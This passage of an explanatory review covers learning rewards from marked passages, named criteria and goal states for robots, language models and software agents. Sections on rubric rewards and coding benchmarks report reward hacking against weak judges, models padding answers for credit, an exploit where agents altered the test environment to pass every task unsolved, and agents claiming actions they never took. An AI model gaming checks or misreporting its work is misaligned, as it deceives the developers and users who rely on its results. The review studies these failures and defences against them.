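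For the kitchen task, the researchers also collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries. People took less than two minutes on average to give 30 answers. The robot learned better from these answers than from the program's answers or from 1,670 answers given by four people. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers and their collaborators, and most had a degree, so they may have been more careful than anonymous paid workers. A real robot, starting with five imperfect demonstrations of each task, learned to pick up and place an object from 130 answers and to draw the letter U from 150.

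HuGE needed about half as many answers as an earlier method in which people directly choose the state to explore from, because f also covers states that nobody has judged. With large amounts of noise added to the answers, the robot took longer but still learned the task. Slow learning can amount to failure on a real robot, where time is expensive. If the answers are no better than chance, the robot explores without direction, and the methods that explored that way did much worse.

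### Goals described in words

A picture of the goal can come from somewhere other than the robot's own camera. In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) trained two networks to give matching representations to an agent's state and a symbol for the goal, and used their similarity as the reward. In a maze with coloured rooms, the symbol was either a hand sign for the colour's first letter or a picture of the sound of a spoken command. With either symbol, the reward picked out the right goal for about 98 per cent of new states, compared with 34 per cent for guessing. But each kind of symbol needed its own set of matching examples.

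CLIP, a vision-language model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, made such sets unnecessary for goals described in plain words. CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers that point in similar directions if the two match. Two 2023 papers used this match as a reward: *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues) and *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues).

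Rocamonde and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid robot sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of eight poses perfectly, including the splits and the lotus position. It held its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that standing on one leg may be impossible with the simulated robot's round feet. One of the researchers judged the results by eye.

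How well the reward worked depended heavily on the model and on the look of the simulation. The robot learned to kneel with the largest of four CLIP models but never succeeded with the other three. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36 per cent. More realistic colours raised it to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100.

The researchers could also tell the model which part of the picture to ignore. They wrote a second sentence, "a humanoid robot", that described the scene without the goal. The difference between the two sentences gives a direction that stands for kneeling, and the program reduces the influence of everything else in the picture:

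reward = 1 − ½ × ‖α × (projection of s) + (1 − α) × s − g‖²

Here s and g are the lists of numbers for the picture and the goal sentence, and the projection keeps only the part of s that lies on the line through the two sentences. The whole picture counts when α is 0, and only that part counts when α is 1. Agreement with human judgements was usually best at values in between, perhaps because the line leaves out something that matters. The second sentence serves much the same purpose as an importance mark.

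### Progress models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models score how far along a task is. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of them. Some need no training for this purpose. *TOPReward*, for example, prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. Others learn from recordings. The most common automatic label is the fraction of time elapsed, so a frame halfway through a successful recording is labelled 50 per cent complete.

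*ProcVLM* (2026) states that "time is not progress" and bases its progress estimates on the current subtask and the steps that remain, instead of on elapsed time. A robot may, for example, spend half a recording lining up a plug and then insert it in a moment. *Robometer* (2026) adds comparisons between whole recordings, including failures, to its frame-by-frame scores. *Event2Reward* (2026) learns from the relations between events in both successful and failed attempts.

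Tan and colleagues' model learned from about 3,400 hours of video in which people had marked the boundaries between subtasks. It receives pictures of the start, the goal and two moments in between, and predicts a *hop*, the share of the remaining distance that the robot covered between those two moments. A move from 60 to 80 per cent complete is a hop of 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining 40 points. For a step backwards, the hop is the share of earlier progress that the robot lost, so falling from 60 to 30 per cent is −0.5. The running total of predicted hops therefore always stays between zero and 100 per cent. The program averages this total with two direct estimates, one measured from the start and one from the goal.

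Tan and colleagues used the result as the potential in potential-based shaping. The table compares this with a sparse reward:

| Setting | Success, sparse reward | Success, with progress | Attempts needed, sparse reward | Attempts needed, with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 simulated tasks | 79.9% | 81.0% | 560 | 395 |
| 8 real tasks | 68.0% | 95.2% | 183 | 150 |

The attempts are those needed to reach 80 per cent of the final success rate. In simulation, progress rewards sped up learning but hardly changed the final result, as expected from shaping that doesn't change the best policy. The gain on real robots was much larger, but that test compared against a complete rival system, so the reward may not explain the whole gain.

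The guarantee also doesn't fully cover this system. The program gives the task reward whenever the model's own estimate reaches 95 per cent, so that no person has to watch the robot. Shaping protects the robot from errors in the estimates along the way, but if an estimate wrongly reaches 95 per cent, the program rewards the false success as if it were part of the goal. An optional check reduces this risk by giving less weight to states where the estimates from the start and from the goal disagree.

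Many tests of progress models ask them to put shuffled frames from successful recordings in order. Tan and colleagues' best model averaged 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the frames were close together, against 0.33 for an earlier model, VLAC. But a model that only estimated elapsed time would get a perfect score on such a test. A better test used 180 recordings of real robots, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. Tan and colleagues' model classified 92.8 per cent of these correctly, GPT-5 83.9 per cent and VLAC 33.9 per cent. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026) tested progress estimates on a humanoid robot in a setting that its model had not seen in training. The model scored 72.32 for relative accuracy, against 56.46 for a general vision-language model.

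The survey lists several remaining weaknesses. Most models miss small changes, such as a slipping grip, and large models are too slow to score every movement. Many models also lack memory. If a robot has to put three cups away, picking up the first looks much like picking up the second, so a model given only the current image can't determine how much of the task is done.

### Which relations in the example matter

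All these measures need a goal, and an example of a goal always includes irrelevant details. A photograph of a laid table shows the fork to the left of the plate, but it also shows the curtains half open. A robot rewarded for reducing its distance to this photograph will also be rewarded for moving the curtains to match.

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, have the robot find out which parts matter by asking. Their method, GEM, starts from a single demonstration and describes the goal as a graph. Each object is a point, and a line between two objects means that their relative position is part of the goal. The reward is the average over these lines:

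R(s, G) = (1 / number of lines) × Σ r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the states of two connected objects, including their positions, and the network r scores how well they fit the goal. A line can also have one or both of two invariances. If the direction between the objects doesn't matter, the program can rotate the pair without changing the reward, and if the distance doesn't matter, it can also move them closer together or further apart without changing it. Each invariance lets the program create many new training examples from one, much like Peng and colleagues' swapping.

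GEM first learns a reward from the demonstration with every pair of objects connected. It then repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a change, such as removing a line or adding an invariance.
2. It retrains the reward on examples altered to fit the proposal.
3. It looks for an arrangement of the objects that the new reward scores highly and the old one does not, and moves the objects there.
4. It asks the person whether this arrangement is acceptable. If so, it keeps the change. If not, it goes back to the previous graph and stores the arrangement as a bad example.

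For the laid table, the robot might draw the curtains, leave everything else in place and ask whether the table is still properly laid. A "yes" removes the curtains from the goal. If a question tests two changes at once, a "no" doesn't show which change was wrong.

The researchers built nine tasks in which simulated shapes had to end up in certain relations, such as one close to another. The robot saw one demonstration and then had to reach the same goal from a different starting arrangement, moving the objects as little as possible. In eight tasks, a program answered the questions. The reward learned from the demonstration alone failed in the new arrangements. ReQueST, an earlier method that also asks about new states, and a version of GEM with random questions both failed to learn a reward that carried over in any of the eight. Versions without the graph changes, the invariances or the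 comparison with the old reward succeeded on some tasks, but only the full method succeeded on all eight.

For the ninth task, three people each answered 30 questions for GEM and 30 for ReQueST. GEM did far better, and correctly found that only the distance between two circles mattered. Three people and one task are very little evidence of how well the method works with human answers. Each question took about a minute because the program had to retrain the reward. The method requires a list of the objects and their positions, handles only pairs of objects, and assumes that the robot can already plan how to reach any arrangement.

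The number of possible goals grows quickly with the number of objects. A plate, a fork, a glass, a vase and a curtain form 10 pairs, and each pair may or may not matter, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible graphs. If all are equally likely, finding the right one would take 10 yes-or-no questions on average, even if they were perfectly chosen, and questions about invariances would add to that. With 10 objects there are 45 pairs, so it would take 45 questions. Netanyahu and colleagues suggest ruling out unlikely pairs in advance, or letting the person also describe the task in words.

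A person looking at the photograph could instead mark the two or three pairs of objects that matter. The robot would need both the marks and the photograph, because it would learn from the marks to ignore the curtains and from the photograph which side of the plate the fork belongs on. A few questions would then be enough to settle whether the exact distance between two objects matters or only the direction. The robot would still need a constraint to keep it from damaging an unmarked vase.

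The features that define success can also differ from those that help the robot achieve it. In Alakuijala and colleagues' pushing task, only the puck's position belongs to the goal, but the robot has to move its arm towards the puck to push it. A designer can use the person's marks to restrict the task reward to the puck and still include the arm in the potential. Potential-based shaping can then guide the arm without making its position part of the goal.

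## How are language models and software agents trained from marked passages, named qualities and required end states?

Both kinds of annotation used with robots also work for written answers and software, because people can point directly at the words or records they mean. A highlighted passage is an importance mark, usually with a judgement such as "false" or "I like this". When people write down a quality that a good answer should have, such as "mentions the side effects", they name a feature and the value they want. The required state of a file or database when the work is finished is a goal state.

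A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts as an action. In the usual form of RLHF, a reward model reads the whole answer and gives it one score, which the program assigns to the last token. A hundred-word answer therefore gets one score for a hundred or more actions.

### One reward for each kind of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked workers to read answers to factual questions next to the source passages and mark three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; wrong or unsupported facts; and missing information. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed fairly well on which sentence contained a false fact and which part of a sentence was irrelevant. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to score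 the relevance of each part of a sentence, another to score the accuracy of the facts in each sentence, and a third to score the completeness of the whole answer.

The program places each reward on the token where the judged segment ends:

reward at token t = Σ wₖ × (score of the segment of kind k that ends at t) − c × log(P_new / P_old)

The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The first two models give +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. P_new and P_old are the token's probabilities under the current model and the model before this training. The last term, scaled by c, keeps the model from drifting into odd language that happens to score well.

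Suppose someone asks how altitude affects cooking, and the model answers with the three sentences in the table, the second of which is false. Suppose also that all the model's earlier sentences were relevant and 80 per cent were true. Leaving completeness aside, the expected reward per sentence is then 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6.

| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Total | Compared with expectation |
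|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Food therefore cooks faster there. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Recipes for mountain areas give longer cooking times. | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

If the program receives only the overall score of 1.4, which is 0.4 below the expected 1.8, it makes all three sentences a little less likely. It would need many more answers to identify the faulty sentence. With a reward after each sentence, most of the correction applies to the second sentence. Some still applies to the first, because an early sentence can lead the model into a later mistake.

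A second experiment isolates the effect of placing rewards earlier. Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to continue prompts without toxic language, using an automatic detector that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One version received a single reward for the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before the sentence was added minus its score afterward. As in potential-based shaping, these differences cancel when added up, so without discounting the two versions' total rewards differ only by a constant. Toxicity still fell further with the sentence rewards, from 0.192 to 0.081, than with the single reward, which lowered it to 0.130.

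The advantage was smaller on the factual questions. People preferred the answers from the model trained on marked errors in 30.5 per cent of cases and those from a model trained on ordinary comparisons in 24.5 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. The ordinary reward model may have been the weak point, since it predicted people's choices only 57.2 per cent of the time.

The three reward models also limited each other's effects. When the researchers removed the reward model for relevance, answers became 76 per cent longer because the language model copied long stretches of the source passages. Without the reward model for facts, the language model stopped using the passages and made things up.

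Both problems have returned in newer systems. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave a small reasoning model +1 for each sentence that its source supported and −1 for any other. Because every supported sentence earned a point, the model began to write correct sentences that added nothing, and the researchers had to add a penalty for repetition. Penalties alone cause the opposite problem. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that strict penalties for false claims encourage short, overcautious answers, and the developers tie the size of the penalty to how well the answer does its task. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead rewards answers for covering points listed for each question.

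### Rewriting the passages people dislike

A mark can also show where to edit. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted what they liked and disliked in long answers and ticked reasons from a list. The language model that had written the answer then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version and the next form a preference pair, and the language model trains on these pairs without a separate reward model.

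Human judges compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings:

| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two separate answers that a person compared | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 |
| Original answer and the complete rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 |

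On the usual Elo scale, the gap between 1634 and 1465 means winning about 73 per cent of comparisons. The 95 per cent interval for that gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Most of the gain came from having a complete rewrite at all, since training on every step added only 22 points, which could be chance. A standard training method sometimes broke the model completely when the two versions differed by a single edit, so the researchers used a variant. They tried only one model, with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

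Coding agents can learn from marked steps too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses human feedback to label each stretch of an agent's work as positive, neutral or negative. One method gives the positive stretches more weight in ordinary training, but this doesn't push the agent away from the negative ones. A second method does so by training the agent to raise the probability of positive stretches, and lower that of negative ones, relative to their probability under a frozen copy of the agent.

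Other projects automate the marking. *SOPO* (2026) trains a detector to find unsupported passages and rewards it according to how much the passages it marks overlap with those that people marked. *Features as Rewards* (2026) finds passages that may be invented and rewards a model for correcting them. Its grader reads the original model's internal activity, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its own.

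### Marked regions in generated images

For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected marks on 18,000 generated pictures. People clicked on places that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, or that didn't match the prompt. They also clicked on the prompt words that the picture got wrong and gave the picture four overall scores. The researchers turned each click on the picture into a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height, then averaged the discs from three people into a heatmap.

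A model then learned to predict all of this for new pictures. Its heatmaps of implausible regions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's, but its heatmaps of regions that didn't match the prompt had a correlation of only 0.21, partly because people can't mark an object that is missing from the picture. The model also found only about a third of the words that people had marked.

Liang and colleagues used the heatmaps to repair pictures. An image generator repaints the implausible region several times, and the program keeps the version with the highest predicted plausibility. They gave examples of these repairs but did not measure how well the method worked. They also trained the generator further, after which people preferred the new pictures in 52 per cent of comparisons and the old ones in 17 per cent. But the program had chosen the training pictures by their predicted overall plausibility,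 which is an ordinary rating. This training did not use the marked regions, and they left the use of heatmaps as a reward to later work.

### Written criteria as rewards

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one particular question, like the marking scheme for an exam. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

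reward = Σ wⱼ × cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose the weights by hand. With some invented criteria, the answer about cooking in the mountains would score as follows:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that water boils at a lower temperature | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Gives lower air pressure as the cause | Important | 0.7 | No |
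| Mentions a practical consequence | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that food cooks faster | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The reward is 1.3 / 2.9 = 0.45. Deleting the false sentence would raise it to 0.76, and keeping that sentence but adding the cause would raise it to 0.69. If nobody had thought of the pitfall, the false sentence would not have lowered the reward.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it doesn't show how the judge weighs the criteria. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the program makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

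In a test on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark whose criteria come from physicians, the models scored:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's single score | 23.9% |
| Judge's single score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
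| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

Criteria clearly helped, but a reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best one. None of these rewards came from a model trained on human comparisons, so the test doesn't show how criteria compare with ordinary RLHF. One fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than lists written for each question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system that did better with both criteria and exact checks than with either alone. It checked the final answers to closed problems and used criteria for open questions.

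### Higher scores and worse answers

In the main evaluation by Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the final test. A later study from the same company, Scale AI, gives reason to doubt such results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which an answer had newly earned credit.

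With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, when it only implied the required statement, or when it was merely on the right topic. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

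The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes some answers with the criteria in view, and the program compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the criteria. The two probabilities draw closer as the model learns. In the runs with the weak judge, they stopped converging around when the stronger models' scores peaked.

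A better judge doesn't help if the criteria leave something out. After training on medical questions with the better judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

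The criteria are a likely explanation. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6 per cent depended on the absence of errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. It is easy to list what an answer should contain, but impossible to list every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more negative criteria would solve the problem, and ran each training configuration only once.

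Several groups are working on ways to stop models from exploiting flaws in rubric-based training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a judge known biases to see exactly when a model starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the criteria and repairs them before training. It also describes an approach that drops some criteria at random at each step, so that the list keeps changing during training.

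### Which features do people already reward?

Nobody has to write criteria to influence a model through features. Ordinary comparisons contain preferences for features too, and developers may not know which. Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search for the features in three steps:

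1. A language model turns both answers in each pair into lists of numbers. The program subtracts one list from the other and trains a small network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild the difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any pair.
2. Another language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The program keeps the description only if it also predicts where the feature appears in other pairs.
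3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Across seven sets of comparisons, these few features had about two thirds of the predictive power of a full reward model. They also revealed conflicts between data sets, and a developer who mixes conflicting data trains the model on contradictory preferences. Reddit users were more likely to prefer an answer with jokes, but jokes lowered an answer's chances in a data set about helpful and harmless assistants. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many of the refused requests were harmful.

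Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data chose the safe answer in 46.2 per cent of test cases, up from 8.9 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The model's results on other tests didn't get measurably worse.

The features are correlated with people's choices but may not cause them. In one data set, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even when someone asks about the environment, which would be another case of causal confusion.

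Asking people what they value doesn't necessarily reveal what they will choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) predicted people's choices from the features of the answers, with a score of 65.59. Adding each person's stated priorities barely changed the score, to 65.53. Feedback on specific answers in a person's other conversations was slightly more useful, which supports using marks on real examples rather than general statements of priorities.

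### Comparing the final database

For agents that use software, a program can check the goal state exactly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records. At the end, a program computes

success = (final database matches the annotated one) × (messages contain the required information)

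Each bracket is 1 or 0. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The full check is:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Database | The only change is a return of item 2366567022, the bottle, from order #W2890441, with the refund going to her credit card |
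| Messages | The agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64" |

The conversation can take any course, but the whole database must match the required end state. An agent that also cancels another order therefore fails, even if nobody thought to forbid it. By contrast, a robot given only a goal photograph or a partial description could break a vase on its way and still meet the goal.

The check still misses some errors. Yao and colleagues point out that the agent may return the bottle without asking for confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules. It could also pass after telling Mei Davis the two amounts the wrong way round. Comparing only the end state can fail to show whether the agent did any work. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), 9 of 206 tasks that involved changes to records finished with no net change, so an agent that did nothing would leave the same final state. *Task Success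 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for a different gap with 201 tasks designed to tempt agents into unauthorised changes, including changes that affect people outside the organisation.

An exact comparison works only if there is one right outcome. Yao and colleagues ensured this by rewriting the customers' instructions until they left no choice open, for example by fixing the payment method. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined every task with a low success rate. The second version, τ²-bench, keeps this principle and adds technical support tasks in which the customer also operates the equipment (*MUA-RL*, 2025). *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) applies exact matching to 1,000 tasks in 10 domains.

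This careful preparation doesn't prevent errors in the annotations. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the agent made all the right changes and correctly gave the cost of the customer's remaining flights as $708. The agent failed because the check required the text "1628". For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), reviewers read all 580 tasks and corrected 101. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has included many corrections from users in the benchmark's latest version, τ³-bench, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates to March 2026.

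### Many right outcomes, and one that only looks right

Programming tasks usually have many correct solutions, so a check runs tests on the finished program instead of comparing it with a reference solution. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how often such tests go wrong. When 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, they flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that could reject a valid solution. Even in the selected set of 500 tasks, 26 had tests that accepted a wrong solution.

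*Veritas* has a language model write the tests, guided by rules about what to check. A test should check the result, not the method, and be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. For example, it should check the type of an error message, not its exact wording. If a database record contradicts what the agent wrote, the test should rely on the record, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

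The resulting tests scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, where 1 is perfect agreement with the official checks and 0 is chance, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven general coding agents. They scored only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve working in a computer's command line. When the generated tests were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work. In training, this is usually less dangerous than accepting bad work, because the agent misses some rewards but doesn't learn to cheat.

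Agents can also tamper with the testing process. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. The official tests ran inside an environment that the agent could modify, and the scoring program accepted whatever result came out. Robot classifiers reported false successes because they misjudged images, but this exploit could have worked even if the tests were correct. To prevent it, the developer has to run the tests somewhere the agent can't reach.

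## How much does feature-level feedback save compared with ratings and comparisons?

Naming a feature, drawing a box or highlighting a sentence takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if it saves more elsewhere. Researchers measure the saving by the number of answers a person gives, the person's time, money, or the amount of practice the agent needs, and a method that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

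### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a comparison takes c seconds and naming a feature afterwards takes another f seconds. Each round then takes c + f seconds, so the person saves time only if the number of rounds falls by more than this share:

f / (c + f)

If c is 4 and f is 3, the number of rounds has to fall by more than 43 per cent for feature-level feedback to save anything. A smaller fall would still look like a saving on a chart that counts only comparisons.

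The user studies in earlier sections held different things equal:

| Study | Same for each method | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, driving | 20 questions | Up to 40 answers with feature queries, 20 without |
| Peng and colleagues, mushrooms | 30 questions | Number of answers, and time for those who compared every feature |
| Guan and colleagues, boxes in Enduro | Up to 30 minutes per run | 2,026 labels with boxes, 2,405 without |
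| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, gaze | Recorded demonstrations | Gaze needs an eye tracker |
| Bobu and colleagues, feature traces | Up to 10 traces or demonstrations | Demonstrations were about twice as long |

Of these, only Guan and colleagues gave each method the same amount of human time, and only three people took part.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studied a different question, but it shows how much this choice can matter. Ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces, one that showed two behaviours at a time and one that let them compare whole groups. They gave 86.7 per cent more preferences with the groupwise interface, and it produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. Holding the number of preferences equal would have hidden this advantage. The policy result is weak evidence, though, because if the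 two interfaces were equally good, the groupwise one would still win at least seven of ten sessions 17 per cent of the time.

Feedback methods can also differ in physical effort, which time doesn't fully capture. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares how physically demanding people found two ways of teaching a robot arm. Its own participants, who answered comparisons about a feature the robot had named, gave an average rating of 3.8. A separate group in an earlier study, who had guided the arm through new demonstrations, gave an average of 31.7 (p = 0.002).

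### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In their 2025 paper, Metz and colleagues compared six feedback types in ten simulated environments. Six of these were moving bodies, such as a humanoid and a running cheetah, three were driving tasks, and one was a task for a robot arm. A program that knew the true reward generated all the feedback:

| Type | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for the total reward of a segment of up to 50 steps |
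| Comparison | Which of two segments had more total reward |
| Demonstration | A segment by an expert agent, treated as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's segment from the same starting point, treated as better than the original |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar steps |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two clusters had the higher average reward |

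Each data set contained 10,000 segments or 10,000 clusters. The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then trained a new agent on that model's scores, and repeated this with five data sets and random seeds.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, with exceptions such as the simulated swimmer, which learned best from demonstrations. In three environments, some feedback types produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

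Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. The errors did little harm to reward models trained on descriptions, but those trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward. Moderate errors in corrections sometimes improved the final agent, perhaps because they kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

A reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent would learn from it. The humanoid performed almost as well as an expert with reward models that agreed poorly with the true reward, while the ant did badly with models that agreed well. Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types matched the best single type for the cheetah, but did no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker.

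### What a simulated description contains

These results seem to favour feature-level feedback, but the simulated descriptions have little in common with anything a person would mark. For each recorded step, the program joined the complete state and action into one list of numbers, then grouped similar lists into clusters. Each description consists of a cluster's average state, action and true reward.

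The formal definition allows a description to cover only some features, but the program always included all of them, so no description singles out a feature. Each description is in effect a precise rating of one imaginary step. To give one, a person would need to look at an averaged set of joint angles, speeds and motor commands and state its reward as an exact number. By contrast, a person who marks "clearance" picks out one feature and gives no number.

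Descriptions also make it easier to learn which steps are good or bad. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point on each of 49 steps and loses 5 on the step where it stumbles. A rating covers the total of 44, so the reward model has to infer from many other segments which step was bad. With descriptions, the model learns directly that steps like the stumble are worth about −5. The 10,000 segments contain up to 500,000 steps, so a cluster covers up to 50 steps on average, as many as a segment, but its steps are grouped by similarity rather than by order in time.

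The test of errors may also have favoured descriptions. The size of the errors depended on the full ten-point scale for ratings, but on what the paper calls cluster reward ranges for descriptions. If this term means the range of rewards inside one cluster, the errors in descriptions must have been small, because similar steps tend to earn similar rewards. If it means the range across all clusters, the test was more even.

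The experiment shows that comparisons are not always the best source of a reward, and that feedback on single steps is valuable when someone can supply it. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult and call for studies with human participants.

Human feedback also differs from feedback computed from the true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour, with each segment's true total reward shown above it for use in unclear cases. In comparisons like the one illustrated in the paper, most people preferred the segment with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect.

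### Why marks can reduce the number of labels

Marking features helps most clearly when only a few of many features matter. Suppose 3 of 1,000 features determine whether a document is relevant. There are about 166 million possible sets of three, and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so finding the right set takes more than 27 labels on average, even with perfectly chosen documents. If the person also marks a different relevant feature in each document, three documents are enough.

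Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, worked out a more realistic version. A person sorts documents into categories and highlights a word or two that gave the category away, such as "filibuster" for politics. The program describes each document as a mixture of *topics*, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Some topics are *predictive*, meaning that they point to one category, and the rest are ambiguous. The program learns which are which in three steps:

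1. The person labels a document and marks at least one word.
2. The program finds the topics to which the marked words belong and adds one to a counter for each of these topics together with the label.
3. Once a topic has enough counts, and a large enough share of them come from one category, the program assigns the topic to that category.

From labels alone, even finding an assignment of topics that is consistent with the data is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. With marks, and if all predictive topics are equally common, the expected number of documents needed to settle a predictive topic is at most a constant times

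|P| × ln(T × k)

Here |P| is the number of predictive topics, T is the number of all topics, and k is the number of categories. With two categories and 1,000 topics, 10 of them predictive, the expression equals 76. Adding 9,000 ambiguous topics raises it only to 99. If all of the original 1,000 topics were predictive, it would be about 7,600. The expression therefore depends mostly on the number of predictive topics, and irrelevant topics add very little to it.

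The theorem assumes that people's marks don't repeatedly point to the same wrong category and that people don't consistently avoid an informative topic. It is a better guide to how the work grows than to the total amount of work. With 200 topics, 20 categories and the share in step 3 set to one tenth, as in the experiments, the theorem requires about 636 counts per topic to keep the risk of any error below 10 per cent, whereas Poulis and Dasgupta used 2.

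In the experiments on six collections of text, a program simulated the marks. They helped most when few documents were labelled, and the benefit faded as more were. When the program marked words generously, the marks did slight harm once labels were plentiful. Five people also labelled 50 documents from online discussion groups. In four of the five groups, the words they marked predicted the category better than the words they left unmarked.

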